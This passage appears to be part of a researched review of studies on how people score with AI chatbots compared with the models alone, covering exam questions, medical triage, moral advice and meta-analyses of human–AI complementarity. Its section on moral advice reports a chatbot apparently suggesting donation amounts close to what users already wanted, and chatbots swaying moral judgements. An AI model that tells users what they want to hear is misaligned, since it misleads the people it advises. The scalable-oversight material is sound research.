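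So in most of these failures, people never received the right answer from the model. In high-school mathematics, people using GPT-4o missed at least 14% of the questions it could answer alone. If the 36% figure applies there too, they saw the right answer but chose another on about 5% of those questions, and never received it on the other 9%. Training people to trust the model more would recover only the 5%.

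The usual cause, according to Chang and colleagues, was that the user asked a related but different question, often an ambiguous one that left out a fact needed to solve the problem. In 69% of the failed GPT-4o conversations, the user's first real message wasn't a near-exact version of the exam question. That percentage alone is weak evidence. Only a third of all conversations followed the benchmark pattern, so people must also have reworded many questions that they answered correctly. The stronger evidence is that GPT-4o was right 50 times out of 50 when it received the full question, but in barely a third of these chats.

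A reply labelled "no clear answer" can still be useful. For example, a user working on the earlier question about which of four numbers does not round to 500 might ask only which numbers round to 500. A good model would reply that any whole number from 450 to 549 does. That reply names none of the options, but a user who compares it with all four will find the answer. A user who has misread the question and is looking for a number that *does* round to 500 will use the same correct reply to choose a wrong option.

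Models may do worse when a user leaves something out and adds it later. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) compared 15 models on six kinds of writing and problem-solving tasks, giving each model either the whole request at once or the same information in pieces over several messages. Performance was 39% lower on average when the information came in pieces. The models tended to guess missing details, offer a full solution too early and then build on it even after new information had made it wrong.

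*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that the simulated users in that experiment were unusually passive, because they never corrected the model's wrong assumptions. It attributes the drop to a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret it. When a second program rewrote the user's messages to make the goal explicit, the models recovered much of the lost performance. Both explanations suggest that a chatbot could do better by asking for missing facts before it answers.

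### When users did better than the model

Conversation sometimes improved accuracy. With GPT-4o, joint accuracy was higher than free-text accuracy on 15% of questions and lower on 57%. With Llama, it was higher on 44% and lower on 39%.

Chang and colleagues examined conversations in which the user got a question right, although the model alone had answered it correctly in fewer than 10% of 50 attempts. GPT-4o gave the right answer in 49% of these conversations, and Llama did in 43%. The user's wording had apparently led the model to an answer it rarely found from the exam text. In about 10% of these cases, the model started with a wrong or unclear answer and reached the right one later in the chat.

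In the remaining rescues, the user chose correctly without getting the right answer from the model. Some must have recognised an error, and others may have guessed well. Users chose correctly despite a wrong final answer more often with Llama than with GPT-4o. This helps explain why the gap between the models shrank so much, because users lost many of GPT-4o's right answers by asking poor questions and corrected more of Llama's mistakes.

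People can add even more when finding the answer requires several searches. In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026), people answered questions with an assistant that looks up passages in documents before it replies. They scored higher than the assistant alone with all three model sizes tested, the largest more than 20 times the size of the smallest. When asking a question directly didn't work, people switched to a more interactive approach, which the assistant could not do alone. Exam questions rarely require such searches, so users have less to add.

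### The forerunner: 30 questions and four older models

ChatBench builds on a smaller experiment by Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*. They chose 30 MMLU questions, six from each of five subjects, and recruited 342 crowdworkers. Each worker took a ten-question quiz, answering half the questions alone and half with access to one of four models. Three were versions of GPT-3 and the fourth was AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1 Jumbo. The models received only what the user typed, without the exam question or its options. People could ignore the model, but they consulted it on 86% of the questions where they had it.

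People scored 69% with TextDavinci, a large version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, and between 48% and 54% with the other three models. TextDavinci's users also needed the fewest messages, at 1.78 per question. People using the original GPT-3, which was large but had no such training, needed 2.66 messages per question and scored lowest.

As in ChatBench, a model's solo score was sometimes a poor guide to how well people did with it. TextBabbage, a smaller instruction-trained version of GPT-3, had the lowest solo score on nutrition but tied with TextDavinci for the highest score when people used it. On US foreign policy, the original GPT-3 did best alone and Jumbo did worst, but people did better with Jumbo than with GPT-3. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model can be useful for looking up a relevant fact even when it can't answer the question itself. But with only six questions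 in each subject, one or two unusual questions could produce such reversals.

Lee and colleagues' experiment gave more support than ChatBench to the idea that people and models do better together. People using a model generally scored higher than either the person or the model alone, except on US foreign policy, where two of the models scored higher without a user. One reason may be the baseline, since Chang and colleagues report that the experiment scored the models alone on letter-only answers. Another is that the models were weak, which left users plenty of errors to correct.

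Lee and colleagues also saw people learn during the quiz to phrase fewer messages as questions and include the answer options more often. One user found that the original GPT-3 worked better when given the start of a sentence to finish, such as "cancer is caused by". Chatbots trained to follow instructions don't need this, but including the options is still a good idea when asking a multiple-choice question.

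### A much larger gap in medicine

The same problem can be far more serious when people have to describe a situation rather than retype a question. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read up to two of ten short descriptions of a patient, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and imagined being that person. The descriptions included irrelevant details about lifestyle and medical history so that participants had to work out what mattered.

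Participants then answered two questions. For the first, they chose what to do from five options, ranging from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the correct choice. For the second, they named every medical condition they thought relevant. An answer counted as right if it included at least one condition from a list that four other doctors had drawn up.

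Three groups had to consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, a Cohere model that can search the internet. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full descriptions directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
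|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a model | Below 34.5% in every group | Below 44.2% in every group |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and did worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would have. ChatBench compared people using AI with people who had no help, so its large gains don't show that a chatbot is better than a search engine.

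The 60-point gap for naming conditions comes from a task that differs from an exam question. People had to produce a diagnosis without options to choose from, and a model that lists several possibilities has several chances to be right. The course-of-action question is closer to an exam. On that question, the average gap between the models alone and people using them was at least 12 points, similar to the gaps for GPT-4o in ChatBench.

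Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for relevant conditions. The models named at least one in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, or about 69% on average. That is about 26 points below the 94.9% they achieved without participants. The share of participants who named a relevant condition in their final answer was at least another 34 points lower.

In ChatBench, by contrast, people had seen the right answer in only about a third of the failures studied. One likely reason for the difference is that the medical participants had no answer options to compare with the model's reply. They had to choose among the conditions the models mentioned, an average of 2.21 per conversation, of which only 34% were relevant. In their final answers, 38.7% of the conditions were relevant, which is little better than chance.

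A close reading of 30 conversations showed how the earlier losses happened. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. Small differences in wording could also lead to very different advice. Two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that it had come on suddenly. That person got advice to seek emergency care, which was right for a suspected bleed around the brain, while the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

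The researchers would not have found this problem by testing the models only on exam questions. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark on 236 medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of its users answered the matching scenario correctly.

### Can simulated users replace real ones?

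Because studies with people are slow and expensive, some researchers have a second language model play the user. Bean and colleagues tried this with their medical scenarios. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their scores on each scenario were also unrelated to real people's scores.

Chang and colleagues had more success after training a simulator on real conversations. The untrained simulator made too few human mistakes and overestimated joint accuracy. The team trained it on conversations about 60% of the questions and tested it on the rest. Its correlation with real users' accuracy rose from about 0.4 to 0.63 for GPT-4o and 0.65 for Llama. But Llama's free-text score already had a correlation of 0.61, so the simulator improved that prediction only slightly.

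More recent simulators still behave differently from people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 of them with 451 people on customer-service-style tasks, and scored both out of 100 for how closely their behaviour matched that of real users. The best simulator scored 76.0, while people scored 92.7. A joint accuracy obtained from simulated users is therefore best treated as a prediction until it has been tested with people.

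### Would newer models change the results?

All these experiments used models that are now old. Lee and colleagues' models came before ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October that year. Newer models would score higher on their own, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether people using them would also do better, or whether the gap between the models' scores and their users' scores would grow.

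Better models might improve people's accuracy somewhat, because they could guess what a vague question means, ask for a missing detail or explain their answers more clearly. On harder questions, people using a model don't always score lower than the model does alone. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people without specialist training answered advanced biology questions using either language models or ordinary internet access. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with the models. On many of the tests, people with the models scored close to or above the models' own scores.

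Other recent work suggests that people still have trouble describing their situation to a chatbot. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this problem the "preformulation gap". A medical benchmark gives the model a case that someone has already put into words, while a patient has to decide which sensations and events to mention. The paper cites a 2026 evaluation in which ChatGPT Health, a later OpenAI product, recommended care within 24 to 48 hours for more than half of the cases that needed an emergency department. In borderline cases, its advice also changed when the description included a friend or relative playing down the symptoms.

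*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) raises a similar concern about practical work. In a randomised trial, novices carried out laboratory tasks with or without language models. Those who used the models more did not perform better, although access helped with one task. The paper suggests that benchmarks may overstate how useful models are to untrained people, because experts write the questions in technical terms that a novice wouldn't know to use. It also says that people with more practice using the models might have done better.

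The gap should be easier to close for ordinary exam questions than in medicine or a laboratory, because the question is already written down. A user who pastes in the full text and all the options avoids most of the failures that Chang and colleagues found in the conversations they studied, but still has to decide whether to accept the reply.

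## Why do the gains differ between mathematics, physics and ethics?

People in ChatBench gained about 30 points from GPT-4o on high-school mathematics and conceptual physics, but only 5 or 6 points on moral questions. People using Llama scored slightly lower on the moral questions than people answering alone. Chang and colleagues randomly assigned participants to mathematics, physics or ethics, so the differences come from the questions rather than from who chose to answer them. But the questions differ in several ways at once, including how well people and models already do on them and what counts as a right answer.

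### The scores by subject

| Subject (number of questions) | Model | People alone | With the model, direct-to-AI | With the model, answer-first | Model alone, free-text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics (95) | GPT-4o | 78% | 92% | 90% | 99% |
| High-school mathematics (95) | GPT-4o | 41% | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| College mathematics (38) | GPT-4o | 28% | 52% | 52% | 73% |
| Conceptual physics (84) | GPT-4o | 55% | 84% | 84% | 97% |
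| Moral scenarios (84) | GPT-4o | 73% | 79% | 78% | 72% |
| Elementary mathematics (95) | Llama | 81% | 86% | 90% | 88% |
| High-school mathematics (95) | Llama | 45% | 62% | 64% | 64% |
| College mathematics (38) | Llama | 40% | 46% | 48% | 41% |
| Conceptual physics (84) | Llama | 46% | 67% | 73% | 62% |
| Moral scenarios (84) | Llama | 79% | 72% | 74% | 49% |

In physics and at all three levels of mathematics, people working with GPT-4o were significantly more accurate than people working alone, but significantly less accurate than GPT-4o alone. In moral scenarios, none of the differences was significant.

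People using Llama scored significantly higher than people alone in high-school mathematics and physics. In elementary mathematics, the gain was significant only for those who answered first, and in college mathematics it was not significant. None of their mathematics or physics scores differed significantly from Llama's own. In moral scenarios, people using Llama scored 23 to 25 points higher than Llama alone, a significant difference. They also scored 5 to 7 points lower than people alone, but that difference was not significant.

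The person-alone scores differ between the two models because different people answered. On the same 38 college questions, GPT-4o's group scored 28% alone and Llama's scored 40%. GPT-4o's users gained 24 points over their own group's score, and Llama's gained 6 to 8. If the average of the two groups' scores, 34%, is used as the baseline for both, the gains are 18 points for GPT-4o and 12 to 14 for Llama. Much of GPT-4o's apparent advantage in college mathematics may therefore come from which people happened to be in each group.

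### One rule that fits most of the scores

Suppose people hand in the model's answer on two-thirds of the questions and their own on the rest, with no skill in choosing between them. On high-school mathematics, where GPT-4o's accuracy is 85% and people's own is 41%, they would score two-thirds of 85% plus one-third of 41%, or 70%. The table compares the scores expected under this rule with the actual scores in the two conditions.

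| Subject | GPT-4o, rule | GPT-4o, actual | Llama, rule | Llama, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 92% | 90–92% | 86% | 86–90% |
| High-school mathematics | 70% | 70–73% | 58% | 62–64% |
| College mathematics | 58% | 52% | 41% | 46–48% |
| Conceptual physics | 83% | 84% | 57% | 67–73% |
| Moral scenarios | 72% | 78–79% | 59% | 72–74% |

The two-thirds share comes from GPT-4o's mathematics and physics scores, so it is expected to fit them closely. The fit does show that the same share could produce very different losses. GPT-4o's users scored 7 to 9 points below the model in elementary mathematics and 21 points below it in college mathematics. When people don't get the model's answer, or reject it, they fall back on their own, which is right 78% of the time in elementary mathematics and 28% in college mathematics.

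Users lose much less accuracy with Llama when they fall back on their own answers, because people alone score nearly as high as the model, and only one point apart from it in college mathematics. Llama also makes more mistakes that users can correct. Both factors help explain why Llama's users did not score below Llama in mathematics.

Someone who mixes the two sets of answers without skill can't score above both. Scores well above the rule therefore suggest that people chose well, or that the model gave better answers to their wording of the questions than to the exam text. The excess is largest for Llama in physics and moral scenarios, at 10 to 16 points.

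*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) describes a "dominance trap" that might explain why people added less to GPT-4o's answers. In the seven sets of medical decisions it examines, a large advantage for the AI could reduce how often people corrected it. ChatBench's participants didn't know which model they had, so they could have learned to trust GPT-4o only from its replies. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o's mistakes were rarer and harder to spot.

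### Why physics is not just more mathematics

GPT-4o raised scores by about the same amount in physics as in high-school mathematics, but it evidently didn't need to write out its working to answer the physics questions. When it had to reply with a single letter, it scored 91% to 96% in physics, compared with about 50% in high-school mathematics. Users still scored 13 points lower than the model in physics, so the need for long calculations can't be the only reason that people chatting with the model miss questions it can answer correctly.

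People using Llama also came closest to complementarity in physics. People alone scored 46%, Llama alone scored 62%, and people who answered first and then used Llama scored 73%. To reach that score, they must have correctly answered at least 29% of the questions that Llama got wrong by itself. This is plausible if people and Llama tend to miss different questions. If their errors were unrelated, oracle selection would score about 80%. But the 11-point lead over Llama falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07), and the lead was only 5 points in the direct-to-AI condition.

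Chatbots with high average scores can also get particular questions wrong every time, and a student who knows only the average would have no warning. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) compared chatbots with 267 first-year physics students on 21 questions about relative motion. Chatbots with high overall accuracy failed some questions completely. Those questions depended partly on reading pictures, so the failures may not carry over to written questions.

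### Testing five explanations

People tended to gain more from AI advice where the model outscored them by more. Across the ten combinations of subject and model, the correlation between the gain and the model's lead over people alone is 0.94, though this is somewhat inflated because both measures subtract the same person-alone score. People can't gain much where they already score highly, but room for improvement helps only if the model can answer the questions they miss. In the GPT-4o groups, people alone missed 27% of the moral questions and 22% of the elementary mathematics questions, yet they gained more in mathematics, where GPT-4o scored 99%, than in moral scenarios, where it scored 72%.

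*Starting skill* is impossible to separate from room for improvement in these scores, because someone who gets 78% right has 22 percentage points left to gain. Skill could also help people recognise bad advice. But Llama's users started at about 80% in both elementary mathematics and moral scenarios, and beat the two-thirds rule by far more in moral scenarios. Skill is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although Llama's few errors in elementary mathematics may have been on the hardest questions. A better test would give the same questions and advice to people of different ability.

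The gains may also depend on whether the particular person can check the AI's answer. In trial runs, Chang and colleagues found college mathematics too hard for most participants, who tended to accept the chatbot's first answer without much discussion. How easy a subject's answers are to check in general doesn't seem to explain the differences. You can check a solution to an equation by substituting it back in, but nobody can calculate whether an action is wrong, so people should have corrected Llama most often in mathematics. Yet they must have been right on at least 45% of the moral questions that Llama got wrong alone, while they could have got their high-school mathematics scores without correcting any of its answers.

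If college participants in the main study also accepted the first answer, they should have scored close to GPT-4o's 73%. They scored 52%, which suggests that many wrong answers came from how they retyped the questions, although some users may have rejected right answers instead. College mathematics may be especially hard to retype because it uses more symbols and a small omission can change the problem. Letting some participants paste the question would isolate the effect of retyping.

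The last explanation is that people have *firm prior views* about morality. Participants were most confident about moral scenarios, although they were slightly more accurate in elementary mathematics. Within each subject, more confident participants were also more accurate, but the same level of confidence corresponded to different accuracy in different subjects. For example, participants who were "very confident" about a physics question did slightly worse than those who were only "somewhat confident" about an elementary mathematics question.

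Llama's users may have kept their moral views when the model disagreed. Their scores are consistent with following Llama on only about a fifth of the moral questions, chosen at random, but equally with following it more often and recognising many of its mistakes. GPT-4o's results are even less informative because people and the model each scored about 73% on their own. Users would therefore get about the same score whether they ignored GPT-4o or copied every answer.

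Chang and colleagues have released their answer-first data, which could settle part of this question. Calculating the shares of answers corrected and spoiled for each subject instead of for all five together would show whether people change their minds less often about ethics.

### What counts as correct in the moral questions

*Let's Do a Thought Experiment* (2023) gives an example of an MMLU moral scenarios question. One person drives very fast on a racetrack, and another does so in the suburbs. Test-takers must choose who does something clearly wrong "according to ordinary moral standards in the US as of 2020". The four options are both, only the first, only the second, or neither. The expected answer is only the second.

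The answer key therefore records what Americans generally thought, which may differ from what is right. According to Morris (2023), in *MMLU's moral scenarios benchmark doesn't measure what you think it measures*, the test includes only scenarios on which at least four out of five people agreed. Chang and colleagues recruited only people in the US, so their participants came from the population whose opinions define the key. The test's design therefore partly explains why participants were so accurate without AI.

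The format also makes the scores understate how often people agree with the key, because an answer counts as right only if it judges two situations correctly. *Skin-in-the-Game* (2024) points out that the two situations are completely unrelated. If errors on them are also unrelated, someone who judges 80% of single scenarios correctly gets 64% of the pairs right, and someone who judges 90% correctly gets 81%. On that assumption, people's 73% to 79% corresponds to about 85% to 89% on single scenarios, and Llama's 49% corresponds to 70%.

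Morris found that language models were 37% more accurate when they judged each scenario separately than when they judged two together. Part of that increase is expected, because a guess has a 50% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question and a 25% chance on a question with four options. But the answer format seemed to matter too. When Morris kept both scenarios together but replaced the lettered options with short statements, GPT-3.5 Turbo did as well as it had on single scenarios, and a smaller model, Vicuna-13B, recovered 63% of the accuracy it had lost. These follow-up tests used only two models and a small sample. In a later comment, Morris agreed that the difference seems to disappear with GPT-4.

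The criticism therefore matters more for Llama than for GPT-4o. A ChatBench user who asked about one scenario at a time would have given Llama an easier task and then combined the two verdicts themselves. Llama's 49% score would then understate the quality of its advice to users, and some of the users' 23-to-25-point lead over Llama would come from the question format. Scoring Llama on the separate scenarios would show how much of the lead the format explains.

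GPT-4o's score on the moral questions also varied with how it was tested. It scored 71% when it replied with a single letter, 80% when it first saw five sample questions, and 72% when it answered in free text. Its users scored 78% or 79%, which is within that range. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that even relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' moral judgements.

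Researchers have also questioned the answer keys of similar tests. In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), both professionally trained in philosophy, checked 100 items from each of three parts of ETHICS, a related set of moral questions. They disagreed with 19% of the labels in the utilitarianism part, which asks which of two situations is more pleasant, and judged that 17% of its items needed more context. They did not check the everyday judgements that moral scenarios questions use, so the 19% is not an error rate for ChatBench.

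### Moral advice without an answer key

Moral dilemmas are even harder to mark, because people disagree about the answer even after careful thought. *A Category Mistake* (2022), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, argues that using philosophers' dilemmas as benchmarks misunderstands their purpose, because they were never meant to certify whether a machine is moral. *MoReBench* (2025) instead grades the reasoning, using 23,018 criteria across 1,000 scenarios. Scale Labs reports that models met over 80% of the criteria for avoiding harmful outcomes, but fewer than half of those for weighing competing considerations.

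When a moral question has no agreed answer, a study can measure how much advice changes people's judgements, but not whether it makes them more accurate. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, asked ChatGPT in December 2022 whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. Its replies were sometimes for and sometimes against, depending on the wording of the question. The researchers then showed one of these replies to people judging a trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person or pushes a stranger off a bridge to stop it.

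When ChatGPT advised in favour of pushing the stranger, 63% of participants approved of doing so, compared with 25% when it advised against. Yet 80% of participants, across both dilemmas and both kinds of adviser, said they would have made the same judgement without advice. The analysis included only the 767 of 1,851 participants who correctly recalled both the advice and its source. People who paid little attention to the advice were probably more likely to be excluded, so the effect across all participants may have been smaller.

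The follow-up study *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) tested whether ChatGPT's arguments persuaded people. When the chatbot gave reasons, 70% of participants advised to push the person in the trolley problem favored pushing, compared with 27% of those advised against it. When it gave no reasons, the figures were 77% and 23%. The researchers suggest that people welcome any advice that gets them out of a difficult choice. They also note that ChatGPT had since stopped taking sides on the problem.

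An AI model can still take a side on a moral question when the user demands a short answer. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) asked two OpenAI models 1,000 times whether to divert the trolley. GPT-4o said yes 41.5% of the time and no 30.7% of the time, and mostly avoided a direct answer in the rest. The newer o1-mini said yes 99.2% of the time. A user could therefore get different moral advice after an update, with no answer key to show whether the advice had improved.

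Even on these dilemmas, some people hold firmer views than others. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, showed 130 people an argument from ChatGPT against their initial decision. About 32% reversed their judgement on diverting the trolley and 37% on pushing someone. People who had been less confident reversed more often, while general trust in AI made no clear difference. The study had no group that reconsidered without a counterargument, so some people might have changed their minds anyway.

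Two more recent experiments found effects that lasted at least two weeks. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, had 124 people discuss 20 dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o that argued either from moral rules or from consequences. People moved towards the approach their chatbot used, and the difference remained two weeks later, when they answered alone.

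*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found similar persistence among 53 people, but its chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway when people rate a second time. The paper reports that further analyses ruled out this explanation, but a chatbot that argued towards the extremes would have been a clearer test.

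In both experiments, the researchers told the chatbot what to argue for. An ordinary chatbot may go along with the user instead. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, gave participants a chance to win £97 and asked how much of it they would give to charity. The average donation was £25.80 among those who first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, £28.30 among those who discussed it with another person and £30.40 among those who discussed it with nobody. These differences could be due to chance.

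People rated the chatbot's advice as better and more trustworthy than the human advice, so they didn't dismiss it. One explanation is that the advice was close to what they already wanted to do. When the researchers asked the model directly, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, when it suggested an amount at all, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as human advisers did. As with exam questions, the model's answer when asked directly was a poor guide to what it told users.

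These studies suggest that "ethics" covers different kinds of question. People readily changed their minds about a strange dilemma after one line of advice, but not about their own money after a friendly chat. The ChatBench questions involve everyday behaviour on which most people agree, so strong resistance to bad advice on them is weak evidence of how people would respond to advice on a contested moral choice.

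### How far do the subject results generalise?

ChatBench used 228 mathematics questions but only 84 each in physics and ethics. Its ethics questions are fewer than a tenth of the 895 that Stanford AIMS Lab's *MMLU Moral Scenarios* lists for the full test. When people went directly to GPT-4o, they gained 14 points in elementary mathematics and 6 in moral scenarios. That 8-point difference has a standard error of about 6 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The 29-point gains in high-school mathematics and physics are large enough to show that GPT-4o helped more in those subjects than in moral scenarios.

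Even a clear difference between two sets of questions may not hold for whole subjects. The physics questions were conceptual and the ethics questions were about ordinary American opinion, so neither set can represent its whole subject. Mathematics is the only subject that ChatBench tested at several levels, and the gains from GPT-4o ranged from about 13 to 31 points across those levels.

The choice of models also limits the conclusions, because GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B date from 2024 and much of the difference between subjects comes from gaps in their knowledge. A model that answered almost everything correctly in all five sets would outperform people most in the subjects they know least, so the order of the gains could change. The order already differs between these two models. People gained about 24 points from Llama in physics but only 7 in college mathematics, which is hardly more than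 they gained from GPT-4o in moral scenarios.

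## How often have people and models together beaten both?

Two large reviews, one covering mostly older AI and the other generative AI, found that people working with AI scored higher on average than people alone, but lower than whichever did better separately, the people or the AI. In some experiments, people and AI together did beat both, but with strong models the overall gains have been below two percentage points.

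### The average over hundreds of experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that pools the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Few of them involved generative AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues released an automated update covering 420 papers on generative AI. The two reviews have almost no studies in common. The table gives their average results as *Hedges' g*, which puts different kinds of score on one scale, with the 95% confidence interval in brackets.

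| | 2024 review | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, compared with person alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Results behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

To calculate *g*, researchers subtract one group's average score from the other's and divide the difference by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out individual scores are. They then shrink the result slightly, because small samples tend to exaggerate it. With 20 people in each group, this correction is about 2%.

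If the standard deviation on an exam is 15 percentage points, a *g* of 0.53 is a gain of about 8 points, and a *g* of −0.35 is a loss of about 5. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the same 0.53 is a gain of only about 5 points. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.53 also means that the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it.

The loss looks larger in the update, but the two confidence intervals overlap a lot, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The update's figure comes from only 54 experiments. Without the eight that differed most from the rest, the loss shrinks to −0.20, which is still clearly below zero. Some of the loss may also come from the method, because taking the higher of two measured scores tends to set the baseline slightly too high when the person and the AI are about equally good.

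The averages are a poor guide to any single experiment because, in both reviews, more than 90% of the variation between results came from real differences between studies rather than chance differences in who took part. The studies' measures included speed and creative quality as well as accuracy, so a *g* of 0.53 isn't purely a gain in right answers. Smaller experiments in both reviews reported larger gains over people alone, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished. Neither review found a significant pattern of this kind for complementarity.

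### When the combination did better

In the 2024 review, the result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat both, with an average *g* of 0.46. When the AI did better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54, but this was also where people gained most from AI, improving by 0.74 over working alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. A weak AI also leaves people more errors to correct and fewer right answers that they might wrongly change. Both explanations imply that people and models together are less likely to beat both on exam questions, because current models usually outscore the people they advise.

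Tasks that involved choosing among fixed options, as in a multiple-choice exam, showed an average loss of 0.27, while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, showed an average gain of 0.19. The gain came from only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant.

In the 2026 update, people and AI together did better when they handled different parts of a task. The 2024 review had found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to tell whether this helped. AI explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone in the update, but made no significant difference in the 2024 review.

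These patterns are only clues about which designs work. Experiments with explanations, for example, may also have used different tasks or participants from those without. The 2026 analysis tested each feature separately and did not correct for the number of tests, so some of the apparent differences may be due to chance. The date of the studies also matters. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues note in *Confirmation bias* (2025) that the studies from 2022–23 in the earlier review showed no overall effect in either direction. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) tentatively link better results in the same studies to participants learning the right answers as they went along.

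### A review carried out by AI agents

AI agents carried out most of the 2026 update, following rules the researchers had registered in advance. The agents found papers by following citations. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol read 15,495 titles and abstracts and kept 2,403. GPT-6 Astra then looked for the full papers, kept 420 and extracted the scores. The system repeats this process on a schedule so that the results can include new research.

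An agent can miss a paper or misread an experiment, and an early mistake affects everything after it. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage and had Claude Fable 5.1, a model from a different company, check 30 as well. Claude agreed with 90% of the decisions based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers. The disagreements over full papers were cases where Claude couldn't get the text.

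Claude checked the averages, standard deviations and sample sizes in 30 papers and found no errors. That is reassuring, but 30 papers are too few to show that errors are rare. If 10% of papers had an error, a random sample of 30 would include none of them about 4% of the time. Two models can also make the same mistake, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than a check by independent researchers.

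The update includes only peer-reviewed papers in English. This rule keeps out some weak work, but it also delays evidence about new models, because researchers often release their results months before a journal or conference accepts them.

### An early success with an unreliable model

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which people chatted with an unreliable language model while answering MMLU questions and questions about a reading passage. They did better than both people alone and the model alone. The experiment tested "sandwiching", in which the model is more capable than its user but less capable than an expert, and the user tries to get reliable answers from it.

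Participants said that they had cross-examined the model and asked it for specific facts, and Bowman and colleagues thought that this had contributed to the participants' success. But when Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that people were less likely to get MMLU questions right when they had exchanged more than one round of messages with the model. The same pattern appeared in a repeat of the experiment. This doesn't fit Bowman and colleagues' explanation well, but it doesn't show that cross-examination hurt accuracy either, because people may simply have talked longer about harder questions.

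Recchia and colleagues propose the simpler explanation that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40 questions out of 100 and would guess on the other 60, with four options each. They would score 55 alone. A model that gets 65% right on both groups of questions scores 65. If the person answers their 40 and copies the model on the other 60, they score 40 + 39, or 79.

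The person in this example beats the model by 14 points without detecting any errors in its reasoning. They only need to recognize which answers they know. The advantage comes entirely from questions that the person knows and the model gets wrong, so it shrinks as the model improves. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same person would score 97%, a lead of 2 points. The lead disappears if the model misses only questions that the person doesn't know either.

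### Choosing one answer by confidence

Later studies tried to combine people and stronger models without relying on a conversation. In *routing*, the person and the model answer separately, and a rule picks one answer for each question. Oracle selection is the perfect version of such a rule, but it needs the answer key, so real rules usually rely on how confident the person and the model are.

*Human-AI Complementarity*, a fact-checking study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), found that people and AI together were slightly more accurate than either alone. According to Xu and colleagues, people scored 80.6%, the AI 87.7% and the combination 89.3%. The combination made about an eighth fewer errors than the AI alone.

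Xu and colleagues then tested routing on a much wider range of questions. They collected 1,886, including 146 graduate-level science questions from a test called GPQA Diamond and 147 from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The model was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The procedure had five steps:

1. The model answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence each time. Its most common answer became its final answer, and its confidence was the average over the replies that gave that answer.
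2. Three people answered the same question and rated their own confidence. Their majority answer and its average confidence represented the human side.
3. On 40% of the questions, the researchers compared stated confidence with actual accuracy and corrected for any mismatch. If answers given with 90% confidence were right only 70% of the time, for example, a stated 90% would become 70%.
4. On the same 40%, they looked for the confidence threshold that gave the most accurate combined answers.
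5. They applied the finished rule to the other 60%, which they had kept aside as a test.

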